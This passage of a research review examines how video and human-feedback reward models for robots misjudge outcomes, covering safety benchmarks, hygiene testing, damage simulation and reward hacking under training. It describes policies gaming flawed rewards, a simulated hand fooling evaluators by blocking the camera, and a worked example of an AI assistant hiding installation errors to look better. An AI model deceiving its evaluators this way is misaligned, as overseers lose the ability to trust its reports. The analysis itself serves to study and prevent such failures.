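Several other benchmarks count runs that reach the goal but break a safety rule on the way. They test policies and judge success with the simulator's own goal check instead of a learned image reward. Their results show how often unsafe runs would earn a reward for reaching the goal, but they don't measure a reward model's error rate.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 24 policies on two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on a tabletop and one in a kitchen. Their rules forbid, among other things, contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres and tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of tabletop runs, but each broke a rule in 18 to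 28 percent of its runs. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful runs.

More capable policies broke a rule in about the same share of their successes as less capable ones. Five of the kitchen policies started from the same conditions, and their success rates ranged from 43 to 82 percent. For each of the five, between 45 and 48 percent of successes broke a rule.

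Fan and colleagues also showed that safety labels contain information that success labels lack. They assembled 607 pairs of successful runs with the same starting position, where only one run was safe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The goal check gave both runs in every pair the same score, so training on that score could not have taught the policy to prefer the safe one.

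A camera could have recorded some of these violations much more easily than others. Violations for tilting a held object too far or pushing a bystander object aside typically lasted one to three seconds. Excessive force typically lasted 50 milliseconds on the tabletop and 200 in the kitchen. Higuera and colleagues' model receives six video frames per second, or one every 167 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond contact falls entirely between frames about 70 percent of the time. A faster camera would record the contact, but an arm touching a cupboard looks much the same at 50 newtons as at 250. Excessive force was also common, with policies exceeding the general force limit in 40 percent of kitchen runs. They exceeded the tilt limit in 47 percent of the runs where it applied, but it applied to only a third of kitchen runs.

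It is less clear how many of the force violations would have done harm. The 200-newton limit comes from a standard for robots that work alongside people, and nobody tested it on the cupboards. With a limit of 100 newtons, the average unsafe share of kitchen successes rises from 46 to 71 percent, and with 500 newtons it falls to 26 percent. The simulator also distorts brief force peaks because of how it calculates contact. If only forces that last at least 100 milliseconds count, 26 to 46 percent of kitchen successes are still unsafe, depending on the policy. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the rule may be too strict for that task. Fan and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real arm and labelled the videos. Four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe, and those violations were evidently visible.

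The rules in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly concern things a viewer can see, such as toppling, dropping or spilling something, or lifting a jar before closing it. Policies trained on safe demonstrations of these tasks still broke a rule in 6 to 21 percent of their successful runs. Two of them had almost the same success rate, 32.0 and 31.8 percent, but broke rules in 23.8 and 17.5 percent of all runs. Policies without this training appeared safe in 78 to 83 percent of runs, but in at least half of those runs the robot never touched the relevant objects. A reward that only penalised violations would therefore favour doing nothing.

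*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people can see such violations. Each of its 97 simulated tasks has a tempting unsafe shortcut, such as pulling a coffee can out from under a bottle. Four policies reached the goal in 33.7 percent of runs but did so safely in 9.8 percent, so 71 percent of their successes were unsafe. That figure is high partly because every task contains a hazard by design.

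Reviewers then watched 240 of the videos, knowing the safety requirement for each, and their judgments closely matched labels that the simulator had computed from exact positions and contacts. The simulator had flagged 99 percent of the runs that reviewers called unsafe, and reviewers agreed with 96 percent of its flags. Luo and colleagues caution that brief contacts and narrow misses may be hard to see on video. Even so, most of these violations were visible. The goal check missed them because it covered only the object's final position, and a reward model given the whole video and the safety requirement could in principle catch them.

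### Contamination

Hospitals have long needed to know whether surfaces that look clean are clean. In *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods* (2013), Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues applied four tests to each of 290 surfaces in 20 rooms of a Boston hospital, after the patients had left and staff had cleaned. Two observers looked for dust, tape, hair, moisture and other dirt. They had put a dab of fluorescent gel on each surface before the patient moved in, and they used ultraviolet light to see whether the cleaners had wiped it off. They swabbed for ATP, a molecule found in all living cells, using an enzyme test that gives off light when ATP is present. Finally, they tried to grow bacteria from another swab and counted the surface as clean if five or fewer colonies grew.

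The table shows the share of surfaces that passed each test, along with results from three other places.

| Setting | Surfaces or samples | By eye | Fluorescent gel | ATP | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rooms, Boston | 290 | 57% | 49% | 66% | 72% |
| Intensive care unit, Taiwan | 569 | 73% | – | – | 91% |
| Intensive care unit, Brazil | 100 | 80% | – | 20% | 84% |
| University canteen | 400 | – | – | 38% | 81% |

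The Taiwanese figures are from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of visual inspection, practices observation and aerobic colony count*. The Brazilian figures are from *Effectiveness of Surface Cleaning and Disinfection in a Brazilian Healthcare Facility*, an earlier study that used cultures to detect only *Staphylococcus aureus*. The canteen figures are from *Bioluminescence ATP Monitoring for the Routine Assessment of Food Contact Surface Cleanliness*.

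Two tests with similar pass rates can still disagree often, because they may pass different surfaces. In Boston, 126 of the 165 surfaces that looked clean (76 percent) were clean by culture, as were 83 of the 125 that looked dirty (66 percent). The figure for all surfaces was 72 percent, so knowing the observers' verdict barely changed the odds that a surface was clean by culture.

This gives a measured value for the minimum error that the cutting board example illustrated with invented numbers. R is 1 if a surface passes the culture test and 0 if it fails. The best score based on the observers' verdict is 0.76 for a surface that looks clean and 0.66 for one that looks dirty, with an average squared error of 0.199. Giving every surface the same score, 0.72, has an error of 0.201, so using the observers' verdict reduces the error by only about 1 percent.

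An image model could consider what kind of object it sees as well as whether the object looks clean, but that might not help to train a robot. The toilet flush handles averaged 134 colonies, with wide variation, even though 84 percent of them looked clean. The bed rails averaged only 1.5 colonies, and 45 percent of them looked clean. A model could improve its predictions by learning that flush handles carry more bacteria than bed rails. But that would give a robot no reason to clean either of them better, because cleaning doesn't change what kind of object it is.

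The Boston result has several limitations. The observers judged the whole surface, while each swab covered a patch about 5 centimetres square. The culture counted bacteria in general, most of which may be harmless. The staff had also just cleaned every room, and appearance would probably have been a better guide to contamination if some surfaces had been filthy. But a robot trained on appearance also leaves nearly every surface looking clean, so its developers would face much the same problem.

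Chen and colleagues also recorded whether staff followed the correct cleaning procedure, which is closer to what a model would learn from a video of the whole process. Staff followed it on 47 percent of surfaces, but 91 percent of surfaces passed the culture test. All three methods agreed on 43 percent of surfaces, and the team reported no correlation between visual inspection and culture. A checklist of correct steps therefore may not predict the bacteria count.

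### When laboratory tests disagree

Replacing the camera with a laboratory instrument doesn't necessarily reveal the outcome the user cares about. An ATP test can't distinguish bacteria from other organic material, as Kotsiou, Gouta and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings*. In the canteen, 178 of the 247 samples that failed the ATP test passed the culture test, though the ATP test missed only 7 of the 76 samples that failed by culture. In Boston, it passed 45 of the 81 surfaces that failed by culture, while visual inspection passed 39 of them.

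*Implementation of ATP and Microbial Indicator Testing for Hygiene Monitoring*, a case study of a tofu factory, found that ATP swabs matched the microbiological result 75 percent of the time. It reports that detection requires roughly 1,000 to 10,000 colony-forming units, meaning cells or clumps that could each grow into a colony. If the reward for the cutting board came from an ATP meter, a board with a few hundred salmonella cells and no food residue could still get full marks. The developers would also have to decide whether the true reward depends on organic residue, living bacteria or illness, since a robot might reduce one without reducing the others.

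Some contaminated surfaces are hidden from view and hard to judge even when seen. Kotsiou and colleagues describe a Hong Kong study of more than 600 channels inside endoscopes, the flexible tubes that doctors use to look inside the body. After manual cleaning that staff had confirmed by eye, 18 percent of the channels exceeded the ATP limit. A tiny inspection camera can enter a channel and show debris or scratches that the walls would otherwise hide, but it can't show an invisible film. In another study they review, ATP readings varied from one endoscope to the next even though an inspection camera had found little visible damage.

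### Damage inside an object

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added a calculation of damage to two robot simulators. Each part of an object starts with a health of 100 and loses health when something harms it, and the object's health is that of its worst part. For mechanical damage, the program splits every contact force into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of the components to get F∥ and F⊥, then calculates

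load = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage per step = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0).

F∥ mainly reflects knocks and drops, while F⊥ reflects squeezing and pressing. The program adds the sizes of forces and ignores their directions, so the forces from the two fingers on the egg produce a load instead of cancelling out. The weights α and β allow for objects such as a paper cup, which withstands a fall better than a squeeze. The threshold and the rate Λ describe how fragile the part is. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and liquids.

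Suppose an egg has α = β = 1, a threshold of 30 newtons and Λ = 2. A load of 29 newtons doesn't harm the egg, however long it is applied. A load of 33 newtons for a single step removes 6 points and leaves the egg at 94, below the 95 that Balaji and colleagues require for a safe run in most of their experiments. The two grips would look the same on camera, and so would the egg afterwards, because the simulator doesn't draw cracks.

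The team found large gaps between how often policies finished a task and how often they finished it safely. A policy that learned from a mixture of careful and careless demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully in every run, but only 35 percent of its runs were safe. GR00T, a general robot policy from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92 percent of runs but did so without damage in only 4 percent. It moved an object from the counter into the microwave in only 20 percent of runs, but all of those successful runs were safe.

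When people operated the robot to record demonstrations, the team could show them each object's health and tint damaged objects red. Operators could see damage even to a bottle that had fallen behind the furniture, because its health bar stayed on the screen. A reward model given the tinted images would get clear evidence of damage that it wouldn't get from images of real objects, which don't turn red when damaged.

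Balaji and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the calculated damage from the task reward. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate went from almost no safe completions to more than 80 percent. An existing policy for moving a cup of water improved from 20 to 100 percent, and one for shelving a cereal box from 13 to 33 percent. These results show how much training can achieve when the reward includes damage, but the damage was calculated from the simulator's own variables, which cameras do not supply.

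The researchers then tested policies trained in simulation on a real robot, with 20 attempts for each method across two tasks. The policy whose training data excluded damaging demonstrations completed 65 percent of its attempts safely, compared with 5 percent for a policy trained without damage information. But the team judged safety by what they could observe, such as toppled bottles and water on a laptop, so the trial doesn't show whether the method prevents hidden damage. In the simulations, users have to set the damage parameters for each object by hand. The simulation percentages therefore show that a robot can complete a task and still cause damage under plausible physics, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often a real robot would crack an egg.

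### Damage that appears later

Some damage becomes visible only after the robot has received its reward. Luo and colleagues let each SafeStage simulation run for five seconds after the robot reached the goal, which is long enough to see an orange roll off a plate. A bruised apple may take hours to darken, and a small crack in a metal part may take months of use to reach the surface.

A photograph of the apple the next day could be a decisive view, but a robot that picks one apple every ten seconds would pick 8,640 more by then. If it trained on pictures taken at harvest, it would receive thousands of rewards before anyone saw the first bruise. The internal crack is even harder to detect, because no photograph will show it until it reaches the surface. Finding it sooner would require something like ultrasound or an X-ray.

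The camera may still record the cause of the damage. If the robot drops an apple into the bin from a height, the video is good evidence that the apple will bruise, and a model could learn the connection from photographs taken a day later. But a model that had learned only from bruises caused by falls would give full reward to a robot that grips each apple too hard and then lowers it gently into the bin.

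## What video reward models credit, and what training does with their errors

When a reward model gives a failed attempt a high score, researchers can't tell from the score whether the model misread the video or the failure happened out of view. To find out, they compare scores with what people saw or what other cameras recorded.

### Failures in plain view

Tian and colleagues tested for misreading by comparing three reward models, ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine, with human judges. Their videos came from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories run competing policies on the same task and a person scores each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWiND learns from elapsed time in successful demonstrations. GVL prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to reason about the frames and then score each one. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. Tian and colleagues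 added up each model's scores over an attempt, then counted how often the model ranked two attempts in the same order as the person did, which guessing would do half the time.

The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement was 60 to 70 percent for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and only 52 to 62 percent for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

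In a trial on the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. When another robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. Tian and colleagues think the models rely on signs of progress that accompany success in their training data, such as a lid getting closer to the table.

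Tian and colleagues argue that a lack of information about force, touch and sound doesn't explain these models' failures, because people judged the same attempts accurately without it. Their argument works well for failures that the human judges noticed. But the human scores were the standard of comparison, so if a person and a model both missed a crack in the plate, the test would count that as agreement. People can also misjudge an attempt when the camera angle is misleading.

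Tian and colleagues improved GVL's accuracy without retraining it by adding examples of failure to its prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, where failures tend to be obvious. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved only when the prompt also included frame-by-frame scores for a bad attempt, which raised it by about 10 percent. To get those scores, the team queried GVL ten times about a pair of attempts and kept a set of scores that ranked them as the human judge had. All the examples came from the tasks used in the test, so developers would need to collect failures of a new task before expecting similar gains.

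*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on failures of the same policy it would later judge. The researchers ran the policy repeatedly from the same starting positions and paired frames from successful attempts with frames from the same moment in failed ones. The difference could be as small as a gripper one millimetre out of line. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 picked the frame that showed more progress only 54.7 percent of the time. An open model with seven billion parameters reached 93.6 percent after training on the pairs, and 91.4 percent on objects it had not seen in training.

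A version trained only on successes still reached 88.6 percent accuracy overall, because many test pairs compared two moments from the same successful attempt. On pairs that compared a success with a failure, its accuracy was 26 percent lower than the full version's. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when a model recognizes failures poorly.

Artificial failures are easier to produce. Lee and colleagues made some by giving successful videos the wrong instruction. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. They made others by cutting videos off before the task was finished. Adding both kinds to the training data reduced their smaller model's average error on a five-step progress scale from 1.45 to 0.85. The improvement came entirely from the part of the test where the failures were artificial ones of the same two kinds.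 With real failures from RoboArena already in the training data, adding artificial ones made no measurable difference on real policy attempts, where the error was about 0.80 either way.

### Motion without the result

Liang and colleagues published a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, with their survey of reward models. It separates what a robot did from what it achieved. The benchmark contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked each moment when part of a task was completed or came undone, and a program calculated from these marks how much of the task was done at every moment. The researchers tested 27 evaluators, 19 of them specialised reward models and most of the others general vision-language models. For every one-second step in which the true state of the task improved or worsened, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction.

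About 90 percent of these steps are improvements, so an evaluator that always predicts a rise would be right 90 percent of the time. To prevent this, the benchmark uses the F1 score, which for falls is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. An evaluator that always predicts a rise has an F1 of 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised models that can work from a single camera scored lower.

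A more common test of progress models measures how closely their scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. A model that only tracked time would get a perfect result without using the images. RoboReward, the model from Lee and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time but an F1 of 0.07 for falls, the lowest of the specialised models.

In some of the benchmark's failed attempts, the robot makes the right motion without getting the right result, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. In others, it uses the wrong object or puts something in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues counted how often these failures got a final score at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The rate was 3 percent for the reward model Flora-Rewarder, 6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 percent for Robometer, but 50 and 72 percent for two other specialised models,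 VLAC-Cut and VLAC-8B.

The general models were better at recognising accidents than mistakes. Each predicted a decline in progress much more often than its average after a drop, but hardly more often after the robot had put an object in the wrong place. To recognise a misplaced object, an evaluator has to compare its location with the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback in any task. Larger versions of the same model were hardly better, with changes in Macro-F1 between −0.007 and +0.027.

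### Scores without the decisive view

Up to three cameras recorded each attempt in RRM-Bench-1K, and annotators labelled every video by how well it showed what mattered for the task. They judged 715 videos sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient. For 347 of the partial or insufficient videos, the benchmark also has a sufficient video of the same attempt. Comparing an evaluator's results on the two isolates the effect of the camera view. The table gives Macro-F1 for eight of the 26 evaluators in this comparison.

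| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Partial or insufficient view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.551 | 0.511 | −0.040 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |
| LRM-8B | 0.158 | 0.215 | +0.057 |

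Only SOLE-R1 and LRM-8B were no less accurate without the evidence, but neither result suggests that a model doesn't need it. LRM-8B left its score unchanged in 73 percent of steps, so it had little accuracy to lose. Even with a sufficient view, SOLE-R1 was only slightly better than an evaluator that always predicts a rise.

In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Given two frames at a time, six of the seven general models predicted progress in 55 to 99 percent of steps. When the same models received the whole sequence at once, their scores stayed almost constant. Constant scores are sensible when a video contains no evidence of progress, but the benchmark counts them as errors because the task was advancing out of view.

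None of the evaluators had the option of reporting that the evidence was insufficient. The specialised models return a score for every video. The general models could have expressed doubt in words, but the researchers' prompts required a score every time, and the two-frame prompt required a choice of direction even if the evidence was ambiguous. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would use that option well.

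When the camera doesn't show the outcome, a reward model should abstain rather than give a low score. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. Training on the wrist-view score would have penalised the robot for a successful attempt.

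Liang and colleagues want reward models to report insufficient evidence separately from a low score. The closest existing output they found is from ProgressLM, which can label a video unanswerable. But it does this when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, which is a different problem from a blocked view. Other models predict a range of possible progress values or ignore uncertain matches, but nobody has tested whether their confidence falls when the camera can't see the task.

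Even if the model abstains correctly, developers would have to decide what reward to give an unscored attempt. If scores run from 0 to 1 and unscored attempts get 0.5, a robot would gain by hiding any attempt that would otherwise score below 0.5. A reward of 0 removes that incentive but penalises the robot for putting the bottle opener in the drawer. Developers could also leave unscored attempts out of training, but the robot would learn nothing about any method that takes the work out of view.

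Obtaining the missing view avoids this choice, and extra views helped on the benchmark. On attempts with three cameras, adding the other views raised Macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.10 for four versions of Robo-Dopamine and by 0.05 for SOLE-R1. When the main view was partial or insufficient, all five models did better with the extra cameras than with a sufficient view alone. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 0.635 to 0.727 when it compared moments using all three views, and it also beat a majority vote among its single-view answers.

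How a model receives the extra views also matters. Flora-Rewarder, which gets them as tiles in a single picture, didn't improve. Robo-Dopamine is designed to take three images, and the single-camera test gave it the same image three times, so part of its gain from the extra views may come from using the model as its developers intended. Changing the main camera altered the models' outputs more than rerunning them on the same input did.

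These results cover only outcomes that at least one camera could show. If no view established whether something had happened, Liang and colleagues left it unresolved and excluded it from the measures of task state. Contamination on a cutting board would be excluded for this reason. A model that abstained correctly would not score any clean-looking board for hygiene, whether the robot had wiped it or disinfected it. This would avoid rewarding the robot for a board that was still contaminated, but it would also give the robot no incentive to disinfect.

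### Training against a fixed reward model

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured what a policy learns from a reward model that misreads some failures. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of the attempt. Robometer stayed frozen while the policy trained. The researchers did five training runs with this reward, each using 5,040 attempts, and five with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

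They used the simulator to classify 512 test attempts by each policy. An attempt succeeded if it left the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. They also ran the initial policy and three policies from each kind of training on a real arm and cabinet, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

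| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's score increased successes and wrong-object failures by about the same amount, while training on the simulator's measure increased only successes. Robometer's score therefore caused the extra failures. On the real robot, the rate of wrong-object failures differed by 14 percentage points between the two kinds of training, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. RoboReward-8B had a similar effect in simulation, raising the success rate by 5.9 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 11.6. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady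 improvement in every case.

Robometer also looked accurate before training. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. For the initial policy, it was 0.850. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and these were easy to tell from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914. For the 72 wrong-object failures it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

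(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850.

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. This was a misreading, because the frames showed which drawer was open.

### Why the wrong drawer became more common

When the penalty β for moving away from the initial policy is strong, the exp(r/β) rule for ideal training gives a simple approximation for any kind of outcome:

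relative change in frequency ≈ (average score of that outcome − average score of all attempts) / β.

The initial policy's successes scored 0.64 on average, its wrong-object failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32. The predicted relative growth is therefore 0.32/β for successes and 0.29/β for wrong-object failures. Both grow at the expense of the remaining failures, which scored about 0.18 on average. A type of failure can become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it replaces.

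Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues also used a second initial policy, whose wrong-object failures scored higher on average than its successes. In one experiment with this policy, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the robot's movements. Over 64 attempts, the policy went from 12 successes and 8 wrong-object failures before training to 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures after it.

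Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot, training with their 8B model raised success from 5 to 50 percent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success reached 75 and 90 percent. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who also saw success rise, because Lee and colleagues' success rates don't show whether the remaining failures had become more harmful.

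### Good enough to select, but not to train

In RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues tested reward models as filters by ranking the attempts by final score and keeping the top tenth. Every attempt that Robometer kept was fully complete, compared with 47 percent of a random sample. RoboReward's top tenth was 93 percent complete, even though the model barely responded to setbacks during an attempt. A filter can miss a setback halfway through because it only has to put finished attempts at the top, but a robot rewarded at every step needs the score to fall when it undoes its own work.

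The filter also had easier attempts to judge. Robometer scored few of the recorded failures like successes, while one in seven of the initial drawer policy's attempts opened the wrong drawer. As training leads the policy to open the upper drawer more often, the next batch of attempts contains more high-scoring failures for it to learn from.

Selection can still go wrong when there are enough candidates. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 attempts by their second initial policy and policies trained from it. Of these, 30 percent were successes and 17 percent were wrong-object failures. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 had opened the wrong drawer. Of the top 256, 39 percent were successes and 61 percent were wrong-object failures. A developer who picked the highest-scoring of thousands of these attempts would probably have chosen one that opened the wrong drawer.

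Some systems select among predicted results instead of real ones. Sudhakar and colleagues used a video model to predict the picture that would follow each of several possible actions, and their reward model to choose among the pictures. This raised success on real tasks by 11 percent. In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a video model generates whole attempts, and a reward model keeps those whose estimated probability of success passes a threshold. The policy then learns to imitate these along with successful real attempts. Success rates rose by 39.2 percentage points, and the team attributes 11.6 of these to the generated attempts.

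Even a perfect reward model can give the wrong reward when it scores generated video. Guo and colleagues replayed the robot's recorded actions in a video model that had learned the tasks only from expert demonstrations. For 11 of 20 real failures, the generated video showed a success. After the video model was also trained on the policy's own attempts, including failures, this happened for only 1 of the 20.

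### Testing and correcting the reward before training

The formula for relative growth suggests a test that developers can run before training. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes and compare each harmful outcome's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. If the harmful outcome scores higher, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts for this test, compared with the 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

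The researchers tried the test on a task in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a second cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack took the place of a correct one. In one of three arrangements, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. In the other two arrangements, the researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared. The test was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training.

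Keeping the policy closer to the initial one did not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures increased at every distance the researchers measured. Instead, after each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score them. A robot that had wrongly opened the upper drawer then got no credit for it. Training on this score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

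The advance test would also work for the cutting board if a laboratory labeled which boards were contaminated. If some of the initial policy's boards look dirty and score lower, contaminated boards that look clean will score above average, and the test will flag the reward. Rendering the scene again would not correct the reward, because putting the sponge and the knife back does not change how the board looks.

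## When people judge from a partial view

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's judgments of short video clips. A person watched two clips of a robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot on it, and then showed the person more clips. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With it, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

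OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a failure of the method. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to fool the evaluators by moving between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A grasp is harder to judge than a backflip because it depends on depth, and a flat image from one angle gives little evidence of depth. The camera was working normally, and better eyesight would not have helped much. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because someone had noticed the false grasp and because an image could provide the missing evidence.

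### What the algorithm learns from people's choices

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of such cases. Let s be everything that happened in one attempt, G(s) its true return, and o = O(s) the record that the evaluator sees. She doesn't know s, so she forms a belief B(s | o), which is a probability for each attempt that could have produced the record. Her estimate of the return is the average

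Ĝ(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 and a miss 0. If an evaluator sees the hand overlap the ball and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the hand has grasped it, her estimate is 8, whether or not the hand is touching the ball.

Lang and colleagues assume that her choices between two records are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they follow the Bradley–Terry formula with kĜ as the score. She usually picks the record with the higher estimate Ĝ, and a larger k makes her choices more consistent.

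Ordinary RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything. It looks for a function G̃ of the whole attempt such that k[G̃(s) − G̃(s′)] matches the logarithm of the odds that she prefers s to s′. With unlimited comparisons, that logarithm is k[Ĝ(O(s)) − Ĝ(O(s′))]. So, apart from an added constant, the algorithm must arrive at

G_obs(s) = Ĝ(O(s)).

In other words, it learns how good each attempt looks to her. Training then maximises the average of these estimates over the policy's attempts, J_obs(π) = E_π[G_obs(s)], but she wants a high J(π) = E_π[G(s)]. G_obs is an appearance-based reward that comes from a person's beliefs instead of an image model. It has the same weakness, because her belief about what lies behind a given picture stays the same while the policy that produces the pictures changes.

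### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far she overestimates or underestimates an attempt:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over a policy π's attempts. Two kinds of failure are defined by comparing π with a reference policy π_ref, usually the truly best policy.

A policy π shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy π_ref if it looks better, J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref), and the evaluator overestimates it more, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref). The false grasp is an example.

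*Overjustification* means that π is worse than π_ref but the evaluator underestimates it less (J(π) < J(π_ref) and Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref)). Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the adviser is better informed but they have no time to plan. A robot would overjustify if it turned every peach in front of the camera to prove that the peach wasn't bruised, and bruised some in the process.

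Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, is that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways ordinary RLHF can go wrong, assuming that each state always produces the same observation and that training finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs. If that policy, π_obs, is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy π* does not have the highest J_obs, then π_obs must show at least one of these failures relative to π*.

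The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any attempt, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's attempts gives Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π). Subtracting this equation for π* from the same equation for π_obs and rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)].

The right side is positive because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. π_obs shows deceptive inflation if the bracket with the overestimation errors is positive, and overjustification if the bracket with the underestimation errors is positive.

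Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantify the same relation in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. An inferior policy can look best only if the evaluator's net error, J_obs − J, favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Always wiping the cutting board was worse than disinfecting it by 0.55, so it could look better only if the net error favoured it by at least 0.55.

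Neither definition refers to what the system intends or knows. Overestimation alone isn't a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues give cases where the best policy looks better than it is, and others where an inferior policy looks worse than it is.

### An installation error that nobody sees

In their main worked example, the evaluator sees only a text log instead of a camera feed. An AI assistant has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a setting that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the error is hidden, because the user dislikes concealment. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p.

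If the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped or it hid a failure. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. Her estimate for this log is 1 − h(5 + r), while a visible failure gets 1 − 5. Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them when h(5 + r) < 5, or

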